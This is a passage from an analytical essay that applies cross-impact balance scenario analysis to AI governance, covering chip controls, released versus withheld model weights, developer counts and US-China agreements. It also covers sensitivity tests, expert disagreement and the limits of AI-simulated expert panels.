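| Released weights promote no agreement | A training limit cannot affect models that are already public | Yes |
| Few developers promote withheld weights | A company can charge more for a model that few others can match | No |
| Many developers promote released weights | Only one of them has to publish | No |
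| Few developers promote a voluntary agreement | There are fewer interests to reconcile, but the leading country may not want a binding limit | Yes |
| Many developers promote no agreement | Any one of them could break an agreement | No |
| No agreement promotes unilateral controls | Countries that do not cooperate rely on their own restrictions | No |
| A voluntary agreement promotes unilateral controls | Talks leave the rivalry in place, though they may soften it | No |
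| A binding agreement promotes verified controls | Its parties want to check on one another | No |
| No agreement promotes released weights | No joint rule discourages publication | No |
| A binding agreement promotes withheld weights | Some treaties would confine new frontier models to approved chips | Yes |
| A binding agreement promotes few developers | Officials have fewer sites to inspect if they license few companies | Yes |

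Twelve of the 22 influences are contested, and some of the scores are easier to defend than others.

The score for verified controls promoting few developers is based on a training limit below the frontier, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Forecasters at the Metaculus workshop expected the opposite effect, but they were considering a limit that more developers could approach.

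Verified controls and a binding agreement promote each other, and both effects score +3, the maximum. The evidence that a treaty leads to inspections is stronger than the evidence that inspections lead to a treaty, so a cautious expert might enter only +2 for the effect of verified controls on the agreement.

A binding agreement scores −2 for released weights, a compromise between zero for a treaty that limits only training and −3 for one that requires controlled deployment. Verified controls also score −2 for released weights. These two scores may count the same effect twice, because a treaty would probably use approved chips to confine the models.

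A score of ±2 is probably too strong for the effect of released weights on the number of developers. Open models have increased competition. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But other companies trained the models Fireworks runs, so its growth does not show that more companies can build them.

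The White House's handling of chip exports in November gives some support for scoring "voluntary" lower than "none" as a cause of unilateral controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, but the department issued its rule on remote access the same day. Good relations may therefore have slowed the controls without stopping them, although the relationship Trump wanted to protect was mostly about trade.

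A zero in the matrix can mean different things, as in Cascade Institute's model. Unilateral controls have no net effect on the number of developers because they hinder Chinese developers now but may eventually help Chinese chipmakers. A voluntary agreement has no effect on whether companies withhold weights or on the number of developers because the existing undertakings contain no terms about either. The effects of the number of developers on controls and of withheld weights on agreement are scored zero because they are uncertain. The number of developers can still affect controls indirectly, by changing whether companies publish their weights or what governments agree to.

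### Three consistent combinations

Only three of the 36 combinations are consistent. The names are only for convenience.

| | Controls | Weights | Developers | Agreement | Consistency value | Total impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open rivalry | Unilateral | Released | Many | None | 1 | 10 |
| 2. Closed rivalry | Unilateral | Withheld | Few | Voluntary | 1 | 4 |
| 3. Verified treaty | Verified | Withheld | Few | Binding | 3 | 17 |

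To check open rivalry, take the four matrix rows for its states and add up each column:

| Contribution from | Controls: loose, unilateral, verified | Weights: released, withheld | Developers: few, many | Agreement: none, voluntary, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral controls | – | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Released weights | +1, 0, −1 | – | −2, +2 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Many developers | 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1 | – | +1, 0, −1 |
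| No agreement | 0, +2, −2 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | – |
| **Impact scores** | 1, **2**, −3 | **3**, −3 | −2, **2** | **3**, 0, −3 |
| **Lead over best rival** | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The bold scores belong to the states in the combination. Each is the highest for its descriptor, the smallest lead is 1, and the bold scores add up to 10.

In open rivalry, governments have no agreement and restrict chips on their own. Developers publish their models because some lack the chips to serve customers, because there are many developers, and because no joint rule discourages publishing. The published models help more companies stay close to the frontier. All of this makes an agreement harder to reach.

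Chip controls are the weakest part of open rivalry. Published models make them less useful, which gives "loose" a score of 1, while the lack of an agreement gives "unilateral" a score of 2. The US loosened its rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November. But Congress, which has no descriptor of its own, seems to favour tighter controls. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill to cover remote access, and that senators have proposed tracking chips and letting Congress review licences. Adding this pressure to the matrix would increase the lead of "unilateral" over "loose".

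In closed rivalry, a few developers keep their models private because they can charge for something others can't match, and outsiders struggle to catch up without published weights to build on. With so few companies involved, governments can reach voluntary understandings, but they still have reasons to deny chips to a rival. This is close to the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario.

Closed rivalry only just passes the consistency test. Each of its states has an impact score of exactly 1. When a descriptor's scores are whole numbers that sum to zero, a state that leads without a tie must score at least 1, so 4 is the lowest total that a consistent combination without ties could have in this matrix. The combination is weakest on chip controls and the agreement. Withheld weights raise the score for verified chip controls to within 1 of the score for unilateral ones. Unilateral controls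 raise the score for having no agreement, and a voluntary agreement stays ahead only because there are few developers.

Under a verified treaty, inspections reassure governments that their rivals are complying, and the treaty gives them a reason to keep inspecting. The training limit and licensing keep the number of developers low, and controlled deployment stops developers from publishing new weights. The impact scores are 4 for verified, 6 for withheld, 4 for few and 3 for binding.

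"Binding" has the smallest lead in the verified treaty, at 3, and its whole score comes from verified controls. If inspections stopped and controls became unilateral, its score would fall from 3 to −1, and "voluntary" would take the lead with 1. In this matrix, a binding agreement and verified controls each have the highest score only when the other is present. The other pressures in the matrix therefore can't produce either one alone. Something else has to bring one of them about, such as a serious incident that changes what governments are willing to accept.

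### Whether a binding limit can coexist with published weights

None of the six combinations that pair a binding agreement with released weights is consistent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest if its limit keeps the number of developers low. That combination is verified controls, released weights, few developers and a binding agreement. Three of its four descriptors are in balance, but weights are not, because "released" scores −6 and "withheld" scores 6.

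This result follows from the assumption that both the treaty and its chip controls discourage publication. The draft treaty would leave existing models in use, so the treaty in the matrix is closer to the hardware guarantees that Petrie and colleagues propose.

Only one of the six combinations, the one with unilateral controls and many developers, puts no pressure on released weights. The two states of the weights descriptor tie at zero there because the unilateral controls and the many developers together offset the treaty. But that combination fails for two other reasons. The other three descriptors together favour verified controls over unilateral ones by 3, because the treaty pushes towards verified controls more strongly than the released weights push against them. No agreement also scores 6 higher than a binding agreement.

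### Whether the present counts as stable

In December 2026, controls are unilateral and developers are releasing near-frontier weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares the gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The other two descriptors are harder to code.

Suppose that an analyst enters "few" for developers and "none" for agreement:

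| Descriptor | State | Impact scores | In balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Unilateral | Loose 1, unilateral 2, verified −3 | Yes |
| Weights | Released | Released 0, withheld 0 | Yes, tied |
| Developers | Few | Few −2, many 2 | No |
| Agreement | None | None 1, voluntary 1, binding −2 | Yes, tied |

Only the number of developers is out of balance, because the published models push it towards "many". If the analyst had used a longer cut-off and entered "many", the same world would be classed as open rivalry, with every descriptor in balance. Whether the present counts as stable therefore depends only on how the analyst defines a leading developer, since no company's capabilities differ between the two cases.

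By the three-month rule, "few" is the better description. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka uses with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which left Moonshot just outside the cut-off. Other ways of counting also give small numbers, but they don't identify the same companies:

- **Benchmark scores:** The programmer Simon Willison listed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. As Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported, it had 55 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of the OpenAI and Google models with 53. That puts four developers within five points of one another.
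- **Computing capacity:** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five of the top frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* discusses the five with the most resources, namely OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Moonshot is not among them.
- **Influence on the direction of AI:** Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* considers the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the pivotal one and argues that these two companies set the pace.

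With a one-year cut-off, there are at least six leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai. That is enough for "many".

The value of the agreement descriptor depends on how much an undertaking must achieve to count. The September summit that set up the channel for AI incidents produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and it extended the US-China trade truce by only two months. But Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that competition over AI would not affect the two countries' later understanding on military AI. "Voluntary" is therefore somewhat easier to defend than "none".

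Together, the two uncertain descriptors give four possible codings of the present:

| Developers | Agreement | Descriptors out of balance |
|---|---|---|
| Few | None | Developers |
| Few | Voluntary | Weights and developers |
| Many | None | None of them |
| Many | Voluntary | Agreement |

Only one of these codings is stable. The best-supported coding, with few developers and a voluntary agreement, has two descriptors out of balance. "Released" scores −1 while "withheld" scores 1, and "few" scores −2 while "many" scores 2. Controls and agreement are each tied with a rival state. All four codings lead to open rivalry if every out-of-balance descriptor changes at once, but not under every succession rule.

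### Where the other combinations lead

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* describes the global rule, under which all descriptors move at once, as standard. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) uses the local rule, under which only the descriptor furthest out of balance moves at each step. A third possibility is the adiabatic rule, under which chip controls would move first, then weights, then the number of developers, and finally agreement.

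The table gives the number of starting combinations that lead to each end point if tied descriptors keep their current states:

| End point | All move at once | Furthest out of balance moves first | Agreement moves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Closed rivalry | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Verified treaty | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Larger cycle | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller cycle | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In a few cases, an out-of-balance descriptor has two equally good states to move to, but the choice does not change any of these numbers.

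When all descriptors move at once, 16 of the 36 starting combinations end in a cycle of two steps. The larger cycle has withheld weights and few developers throughout, but it alternates between these two situations:

- a binding agreement with unilateral controls
- verified controls with only a voluntary agreement.

In the first situation, the treaty gives governments a reason to adopt verified controls, but it is hard to sustain without them. Succession under the global rule changes both descriptors at once, so governments then have the inspections without the treaty. The inspections lose their support while governments gain a new reason to sign, and the next step restores the first situation. Real governments would probably not repeat this forever. The cycle shows that verified controls and a binding agreement depend on each other, and that the global rule cannot establish one before changing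 the other.

If the descriptor furthest out of balance moves first, both situations lead to the verified treaty. With a binding agreement and unilateral controls, the controls are out of balance by 5 and the agreement by 2, so governments adopt verified controls. With verified controls and a voluntary agreement, the agreement is out of balance by 3 and the controls by 1, so governments sign a treaty.

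The smaller cycle has released weights and many developers throughout. It alternates between a binding agreement with unilateral controls and no agreement with verified controls. The second combination is impossible by definition because verified controls require at least a voluntary agreement, so the cycle could not actually occur. Under the local rule, both combinations lead to open rivalry. When many developers are publishing their models, the treaty is out of balance by 6 and collapses before governments can introduce inspections.

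Four of the 36 starting combinations pair verified controls with no agreement. Leaving them out reduces the larger cycle's basin from 14 to 11 and the smaller one's from 2 to 1, but does not change the basins of the three consistent combinations under the global rule.

If the agreement descriptor is updated last, every starting combination with a binding agreement leads to the verified treaty, and no others do, whatever the order of the other three descriptors. A binding agreement lasts long enough for governments to adopt verified controls, which then sustain it. Without one, governments abandon verified controls before they can negotiate an agreement.

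Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which most of the verification tools come before the treaty. This path looks less promising under the adiabatic rule than under the local rule, which ignores how long each change takes. Verified controls with a voluntary agreement lead to the verified treaty under the local rule, but under the adiabatic rule they lead to closed rivalry if governments can change chip rules faster than they can conclude a treaty. Laws or contracts that made early inspections hard to abandon could therefore matter as much as the inspections. The tools may also outlast the joint controls, because companies have their own reasons to want secure chips.

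*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* describes the dynamic version of the method as structured expert judgement for exploration and stress-testing, and distinguishes it from dynamics that economists validate against data. A verified treaty therefore does not become more likely when its basin grows from 4 to 16 combinations under a different rule.

### The effects of a single change

We can also examine the three consistent combinations by changing one descriptor in each and seeing whether it moves back. The table leaves out the impossible pairing of verified controls and no agreement.

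| Starting point | Change | All move at once | Furthest out of balance moves first | Agreement moves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | Loose controls, withheld weights, few developers or a voluntary agreement | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| | Binding agreement | Smaller cycle | Returns | Verified treaty |
| Closed rivalry | Loose controls or no agreement | Returns | Returns | Returns |
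| | Released weights | Open rivalry | Open rivalry | Returns |
| | Many developers | Open rivalry | Open rivalry | Open rivalry |
| | Verified controls | Larger cycle | Verified treaty | Returns |
| | Binding agreement | Larger cycle | Verified treaty | Verified treaty |
| Verified treaty | Released weights or many developers | Returns | Returns | Returns |
| | Loose or unilateral controls | Larger cycle | Returns | Returns |
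| | Voluntary agreement | Larger cycle | Returns | Closed rivalry |

Open rivalry is hard to leave through small steps. If governments relaxed chip controls or added a voluntary agreement, or if developers stopped publishing their weights, the other descriptors would reverse the change under all three rules. Only a binding agreement could lead to a different combination, and only if it lasted long enough for verified controls to follow.

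Closed rivalry is easier to disrupt. An increase in the number of leading developers ends it under every rule, because more of them then have reasons to publish their models, and the published models help still more companies keep up. Reducing the number of developers afterward does not restore closed rivalry, because the published weights would increase the number again.

The verified treaty holds under every rule when the weights or developers change. For example, if one company published a near-frontier model, the treaty and the controls would still discourage others from following. This result overstates how safe the treaty would be if the published model were dangerous, because nobody could recall the copies. Succession can move a descriptor from "released" back to "withheld", but here that means only that developers stop publishing models close to the frontier and the old ones fall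 behind. Under a strict limit on training, the old models might never fall behind.

The evidence best supports coding the present as closed rivalry with released weights. If the companies near the frontier first stopped publishing their weights for long enough, the present would become closed rivalry. If more developers first came within three months of the best model, it would move towards open rivalry, and the voluntary agreement would lose its support.

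There is an argument for each route. Companies can change their release policies within weeks, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, whereas building a frontier developer takes years. But near-frontier weights count as released as long as one company publishes them, even if all the others close their models. Moonshot needs only a slightly better model to get back within the three-month cut-off, and a few such companies would change "few" to "many".

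## How far the results depend on the judgments

Twelve of the 22 nonzero influences in the worked matrix are contested, so another analyst could reasonably score them differently. Some changes to the scores leave all three consistent combinations in place, but one change removes the closed rivalry combination, and three changes made together make a binding agreement consistent with released weights.

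### Four changes to the matrix

| Change | Scores before | Scores after | Consistent combinations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral controls discourage the release of weights | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | The same three |
| A voluntary agreement has no effect on controls | 0, +1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | Open rivalry and the verified treaty |
| The lack of an agreement favours loose controls | 0, +2, −2 | +1, 0, −1 | The same three, but open rivalry has loose controls |
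| Verified controls have no effect on weights or developers, and a binding agreement has none on weights | −2, +2 (weights); +2, −2 (developers) | 0, 0 | The same three, plus a treaty with released weights and many developers |

**Unilateral controls and weights.** The evidence that chip controls encourage open release is weak enough that an expert could give this judgment the opposite sign. In open rivalry, "released" would then get −1 from unilateral controls, +1 from many developers and +1 from the lack of an agreement. Its total of 1 would still be higher than the −1 for "withheld", but its lead would fall from 6 to 2. Closed rivalry would become more stable, and the verified treaty would be unaffected because it doesn't include unilateral controls.

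This change does affect the outcome reached from the present. The best-supported coding of December 2026 has few developers and a voluntary agreement. With the original scores, the descriptor for weights is out of balance by 2 and the one for the number of developers by 4. If the descriptor furthest out of balance moves first, the number of developers rises and the result is open rivalry. With the sign reversed, the descriptor for weights is out of balance by 6, so the first change is that developers stop publishing weights, and the result is closed rivalry. Moving all descriptors at once also gives open rivalry before the change and closed rivalry after it.

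**Voluntary agreement and controls.** Closed rivalry depends on the judgment that a voluntary agreement favors unilateral controls (+1) over verified ones (−1) and has no effect on loose ones (0). Withheld weights contribute −1 to loose controls, 0 to unilateral and +1 to verified, so unilateral controls lead verified ones by 1 to 0 in total. Without the agreement's contribution, verified controls would lead by 1 to 0. Once governments adopted verified controls, a binding agreement would score 3 and a voluntary one 0, so closed rivalry would turn into the verified treaty.

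Whether the result is a lasting rivalry or a treaty therefore depends on a single point, which comes from an influence that is not marked as contested in the matrix. The result also depends on the contested judgment that withheld weights promote verified controls. If that influence were also zero, all three kinds of control would tie, and closed rivalry would remain consistent, with a consistency value of zero.

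**No agreement and controls.** Governments without an agreement might compete to sell chips instead of denying them to one another. In open rivalry, loose controls would then score 2 (1 from released weights and 1 from the lack of an agreement) and unilateral controls 0. Loose controls would therefore replace unilateral ones in that scenario, the other three descriptors would keep their states, and the consistency value would rise from 1 to 2.

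**The treaty's effects on weights and developers.** The fourth combination has verified controls, released weights, many developers and a binding agreement. Its controls and agreement are already in balance in the original matrix. The table shows why weights and developers come into balance only with all three changes.

| Influences set to zero | Weights: released, withheld | Developers: few, many | Consistent? |
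|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3, 3 | 1, −1 | No |
| Both influences on weights | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | No |
| Both influences of verified controls | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | No |
| Binding agreement on weights, verified controls on developers | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | No |
| All three | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Yes |

Together, the three changes describe a treaty that limits training but not the use of published models, and sets the limit high enough for newcomers to catch up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues meets the first condition but not the second, because its limit is far below the frontier.

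An expert could also reconcile that draft with released weights by arguing that a binding agreement actively promotes "released", because published models never fall behind if nobody may train a better one. Suppose the agreement contributes +3 to "released" and −3 to "withheld", and verified controls have no effect on weights. With few developers contributing −2 to "released", it scores 1 and "withheld" scores −1. Verified controls, released weights, few developers and a binding agreement then form a consistent combination with a value of 2, and the original verified treaty is no longer consistent. Whether a binding limit can coexist with published weights therefore depends mostly on what the treaty says.

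The changes also interact. If an expert made all four changes in the first table, no consistent combination would include unilateral controls. But only one of the four removes them from open rivalry, and only one removes closed rivalry.

### How much error each combination can absorb

A combination's consistency value shows how small an error could overturn it. Because the scores in each judgment group sum to zero, an expert who raises a rival state by one point might lower the chosen state by one, which cuts the chosen state's lead over the rival by two points. One such shift can make either open or closed rivalry inconsistent, since both have a consistency value of 1. The verified treaty has a value of 3, so it stays consistent after any single shift of this kind, but some pairs of shifts would make it inconsistent.

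To judge how much a particular change matters, an analyst needs the leads of all four descriptors, not just the smallest. Reversing the effect of unilateral controls on weights cuts a lead of 6 by 4, so open rivalry survives. Removing the effect of a voluntary agreement on controls cuts a lead of 1 by only 2, but that is enough to remove closed rivalry.

Another test is to accept combinations that are slightly inconsistent. Thompson (2026), in *A methodology for consistent scenario construction through novel crowdsourcing*, reports fully consistent combinations and then relaxes the threshold to 3 in a study of renewable energy and to 4 in a study of AI in universities. In the worked matrix, allowing a descriptor to trail its best rival by 1 adds two combinations, open rivalry with loose controls and closed rivalry with no agreement. Both are variations on combinations already in the list.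 Every combination of a binding agreement with released weights has at least one descriptor that trails by 6 or more. A threshold of 6 would accept 30 of the 36 combinations, so it would exclude very few.

Random sampling changes all the scores at once. Suppose that every score has an independent, normally distributed error. Each comparison between two states involves six scores, two from each of the other three descriptors, so the standard deviation of a lead is √6, or about 2.4, times that of a single score. Ignoring the limits of the −3 to +3 scale, the chance that each combination stays consistent is roughly:

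| Combination | Standard deviation of 0.3 per score | Standard deviation of 1 per score |
|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | 91% | 55% |
| Closed rivalry | 83% | 21% |
| Verified treaty | Over 99% | 87% |

Closed rivalry and open rivalry have the same consistency value, but closed rivalry does worse because all four of its descriptors have leads of only 1 or 2.

These percentages assume that the errors are unrelated, which is often wrong. With a standard deviation of 1, the combination of the treaty, released weights and many developers would be consistent in fewer than one sample in a thousand. Yet an expert who had a different treaty in mind would change all three of the necessary scores together. Random sampling can therefore miss a single large misunderstanding, although it represents many small mistakes well.

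*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, by Andrew Ross of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, offers a better way to handle such cases. It separates uncertainty about individual scores from differences between "worlds", each with its own matrix, which stays fixed for a whole run. An analyst of AI governance could use one matrix for a treaty that limits only training and another for a treaty that confines frontier models to approved chips, then add random errors to each. Ross warns that if the worlds also differ in the size of their random shocks, the analyst can't attribute a difference in results to the matrix alone.

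### When experts disagree

Disagreements among a panel's experts are more informative than invented errors, but only if the analyst keeps them. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book describes several ways to handle them, including summing the experts' matrices, asking the experts to reconsider over several rounds, and evaluating each matrix separately. With separate evaluation, the analyst can require a combination to pass in a minimum share of the matrices.

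Averaging experts' matrices can hide a result that half the panel supports. Suppose one expert fills in the original matrix and another sets the three treaty influences to zero. In their average, each of these influences has half its original strength, which matches neither expert's judgment. "Released" then gets −1 from verified controls, −1 from the binding agreement and +1 from many developers, so it loses, −1 to 1. The average matrix has only the original three consistent combinations, although the treaty with released weights is consistent in the second expert's matrix.

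*Integrating political economy and financial markets in qualitative scenario analysis*, a recent study of European climate policy by Bohnet, Fliegel and colleagues, shows what a real elicitation involves. The researchers contacted 49 experts, and 21 completed the survey. They used 15 descriptors with two states each, which gives 210 possible influences of one descriptor on another. They set 21 of these to zero in advance because they saw no direct effect, and divided the rest among five groups of experts. Each expert answered between 63 and 75 questions in two sessions of up to half an hour, and each influence received 6.2 answers on average. The researchers then discussed the results with experts in a workshop.

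To keep the survey short, Bohnet and colleagues asked for only one of the four scores in each influence and inferred the others. If an expert thought that warming towards 3°C would raise income inequality, for example, the researchers assumed that warming towards 1.5°C would lower it by the same amount. Every influence therefore works the same way in reverse, so by Weimer-Jehle's theorem the exact opposite of any consistent combination is also consistent. The study found two consistent scenarios, one that meets the climate goal and one that misses it. With this questionnaire, it could not have found only one, whatever the experts answered.

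There seems to be little evidence on how closely experts agree about cross-impact judgments. Bohnet and colleagues identify influences on which their experts disagreed, and suggest that the disagreement reflects either unsettled science or findings that have not reached practitioners. For AI, the closest evidence comes from differences between groups of respondents in Kilian and colleagues' survey and in the IAPS forecasts. Neither study shows whether two experts would agree that an influence is positive or negative.

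### One model playing five experts

Andrew Ross and Alan Ross used an AI model to simulate an expert panel instead of recruiting one. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview played all five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 descriptors with three states each, which form about 14 million combinations, and scored every influence between the descriptors. They were instructed to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but they had to reach one consensus on each item.

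The panel gave every score a confidence code from 1 to 5, which set how far the score could vary between runs. A score with the highest confidence had a standard deviation of 0.2, and one with the lowest had 1.5. These spreads grew by half between 2025 and 2050, so that later influences were less certain. Ross and Ross also added two kinds of random shock:

- **Structural shocks** change the scores in the matrix, with a scale of 0.3. Robustness is the share of runs in which a combination stays consistent despite them.
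- **Dynamic shocks** change the impact scores during succession and partly persist from one five-year period to the next. They can tip a descriptor between two states that are almost equally well supported.

Across 10,000 runs, the share of pathways with emissions in line with net zero rose towards 2050. Ross and Ross attribute this to the panel's judgments that policy, renewable energy and better grids support that outcome. A second simulated panel then chose one pathway, in which climate policy becomes strict in 2045. The panel had allowed policy to change at random between periods, and the 2045 change was one of these random changes, not a result of the matrix. Anyone who reads the chosen pathway as a causal account could easily miss this.

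The confidence codes cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes confidently. All five simulated experts draw on the same training data, so they are not independent sources, and a misconception about energy policy would probably affect several of them. If the errors of five raters had a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores would reduce the error only as much as averaging 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for the simulated panel. Requiring consensus also removes any differences between the experts from the matrix, though the transcripts, at more than 250,000 words, preserve their arguments.

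Ross and Ross suggest that a different AI model could play each expert. The experts' errors would then probably be less similar, although models trained on much of the same text may still share errors. Ross and Ross did not compare their panel's scores with those of human experts or a second model. In the race experiment discussed earlier, AI models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason to make such a comparison before relying on simulated experts.

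A simulated panel is still useful for finding mechanisms an analyst has overlooked and for testing the wording of questions. The analyst can also use it to repeat an elicitation with little effort after the definition of a state changes. But a hundred runs of one model show how much that model's answers vary, not how much informed people disagree.

### Whether consistent combinations are probable

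Homer-Dixon and colleagues at the Cascade Institute argue that consistent combinations are the world's "most probable futures" because they reinforce themselves and persist. Zhao (2023) makes a similar inference in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*. He calculates the consistent combinations for several periods, picks the one with the largest basin in each, and calls the resulting chain the most probable path.

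This argument has some merit, because a world that changed at random and left unstable combinations quickly would spend most of its time in stable ones. But a stable combination may be hard to reach, and an unstable one may last for years if governments change slowly. The best-supported coding of December 2026, for example, is inconsistent.

The Cascade model also shows how much basins can change between versions. In Homer-Dixon's 2026 version, the basin of the Hope attractor, the one good outcome, contains 51,733 starting combinations, or 1.3 percent of the total, up from 0.3 percent in the earlier version. The team had changed the succession rule so that only the descriptor furthest out of balance moves, and only to states it could plausibly reach next. But the Hope attractor's total impact score also rose, from 81 to 85. A new succession rule cannot change that total, so the impact scores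 must have changed too. The nearly fivefold increase in the basin's size does not mean that the outcome became five times as likely.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues expect errors in their scores to be mostly unbiased and therefore to cancel out. Unbiased errors do partly cancel when the analyst adds the scores. But most of the consistent combinations in the 2025 version involve ties. Even a small error in favour of the tied state would remove such a combination, though a nearly identical one would often remain.

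Ahti Salo of Aalto University in Finland and three colleagues make the opposite criticism in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They argue that leaving out probabilities is a serious problem when people use the method to assess risk. A safety assessment should not underestimate the danger, but one that covers only consistent combinations may leave out the risks in all the others. In an example that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, only 3 of 324 combinations are consistent, and Salo and colleagues construct small matrices with no consistent combinations.

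Defenders of the method have a good answer to the complaint about small numbers. Finding no consistent combination can be a valid result, because the matrix may describe a system that never settles, like the trendsetter and the imitator. Salo and colleagues concede that the method need not make a system look too safe if analysts deliberately add dangerous combinations to the consistent ones, but they object that it gives analysts no way to tell whether they have added enough.

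This objection is hard to answer in AI governance. Released weights and a binding agreement are inconsistent in the worked matrix, but they could coexist for a few months before the treaty collapsed or developers stopped publishing. If the models were dangerous, those months could be enough for serious harm. A government preparing for emergencies should therefore plan for more than the three consistent combinations.

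Salo and colleagues instead propose giving each pair of states a multiplier, which is the chance of both occurring divided by what that chance would be if the states were unrelated. Suppose a binding agreement has a 10 percent chance and released weights have a 60 percent chance. If the multiplier is 0.5, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 3 percent. The chance of a binding agreement with withheld weights must then be the remaining 7 percent, which makes the multiplier for that pair 1.75. An expert who gave any other figure would contradict their own forecasts. When several probability distributions fit the experts' statements, an optimisation program can find the highest level of risk among them.

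Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, develop this into a method that gives every combination a probability, and apply it to the effects of 3D printing on Finland's armed forces. They acknowledge that methods without probabilities are easy to use and suit exploration, but an analyst can't combine them with risk analysis or use them to calculate the expected value of a decision. They list seven objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios and think their method partly answers three. The other four concern changing conditions, crucial decisions, the subjectivity of judgments and how to combine judgments, and they think careful elicitation can arguably address these. That seems optimistic for treaties between two governments, which depend on a few decisions that nobody can repeat.

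A multiplier also doesn't show which development influences the other. It would be 0.5 whether treaties discourage releases, releases discourage treaties, or something else discourages both. The worked matrix needs the direction of influence to show what follows when one descriptor changes, so the two methods serve different purposes. The percentages in the table of random errors measure the reliability of the scores and are not forecasts of either kind. Ross likewise stresses that the frequencies in simulated pathways are not probabilities of scenarios.

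### What changing the scores does not test

Varying the scores cannot show the effect of a descriptor missing from the matrix, such as a serious AI incident. Suppose that while governments are responding to it, the incident contributes −2 to no agreement, −1 to a voluntary one and +3 to a binding one. In closed rivalry, the totals become −2, 0 and 2, so governments sign a binding agreement, and verified controls follow. The verified treaty would last after the incident had faded. In open rivalry, the totals are 1, −1 and 0, so there is still no agreement. In this matrix, the incident leads to a treaty only if few developers have near-frontier models and they keep the weights private.

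Other missing descriptors include who governs the United States, how quickly China can make its own advanced chips, and whether each country trusts the other to respect its autonomy. If these stayed constant, the analyst could include their effects in the existing scores. The role-played exercises suggest they change, since a new president ended some international understandings.

The definitions of the states can affect the results as much as the scores do. "Binding" covers both a treaty that does not restrict published models and one that confines new models to approved chips. The three influences that together produce the fourth combination all depend on this distinction. Splitting "binding" into two states would let an expert score each treaty separately, though the effects of verified controls would need the same treatment. The cut-off for leading developers matters in the same way.

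The scores depend on the time horizon. The matrix gives unilateral controls no net effect on the number of developers because their early and late effects may differ. An analyst could instead enter +1 for "few" and −1 for "many" in the near term, then reverse the signs for the 2030s. All three combinations are consistent in both periods. In the later period, however, "few" and "many" tie in closed rivalry, so its consistency value falls from 1 to 0. A stronger effect in that period would make closed rivalry inconsistent.

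Zhao suggests building the matrices for all periods at the same time, with the same descriptors in each. This requires experts to judge how influences will change, which is harder than judging current influences. Zhao also notes that choosing the largest basin in each period could produce a chain that jumps from a very good outcome to a very bad one. The 2026 version of the Cascade model has a related problem, because a descriptor can be in any of its states at any time until 2100, but the judgments concern influences in 2040.

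The most convincing test would compare old cross-impact studies with what happened afterwards. Salo and colleagues recommend this for probabilistic judgments, since an analyst can check how often the outcomes matched the stated ratios. For a cross-impact balance, an analyst would record the state of every descriptor at regular intervals and check whether inconsistent combinations lasted for less time than consistent ones. Weimer-Jehle's book includes an application to the Iran nuclear deal, which might be a good candidate because it concerns an international agreement whose later history is known. The test would need many studies, since one wrong score or missing descriptor could explain a single surprising outcome.

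*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) provides a partial model, although it uses automated planning instead of cross-impact judgments. Its program started from data on six countries as of 1 January 2021 and generated every outcome it could reach within five events. Five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario. By January 2026, three wars had broken out among the six countries, and all three appeared in the scenarios. If each war involved one pair, five pairs chosen at random would have included all three about 2 percent of the time. A similar set of scenarios for shipping routes included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but did not include the factory stoppages of January 2024.

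This is less impressive than a forecast made in 2021, because the researchers wrote the rules in 2026, when they knew what had happened. But Abdelwahed and colleagues reported a miss and outcomes that did not occur, and a retrospective test of cross-impact studies should include both.

### How to put the matrix to a panel

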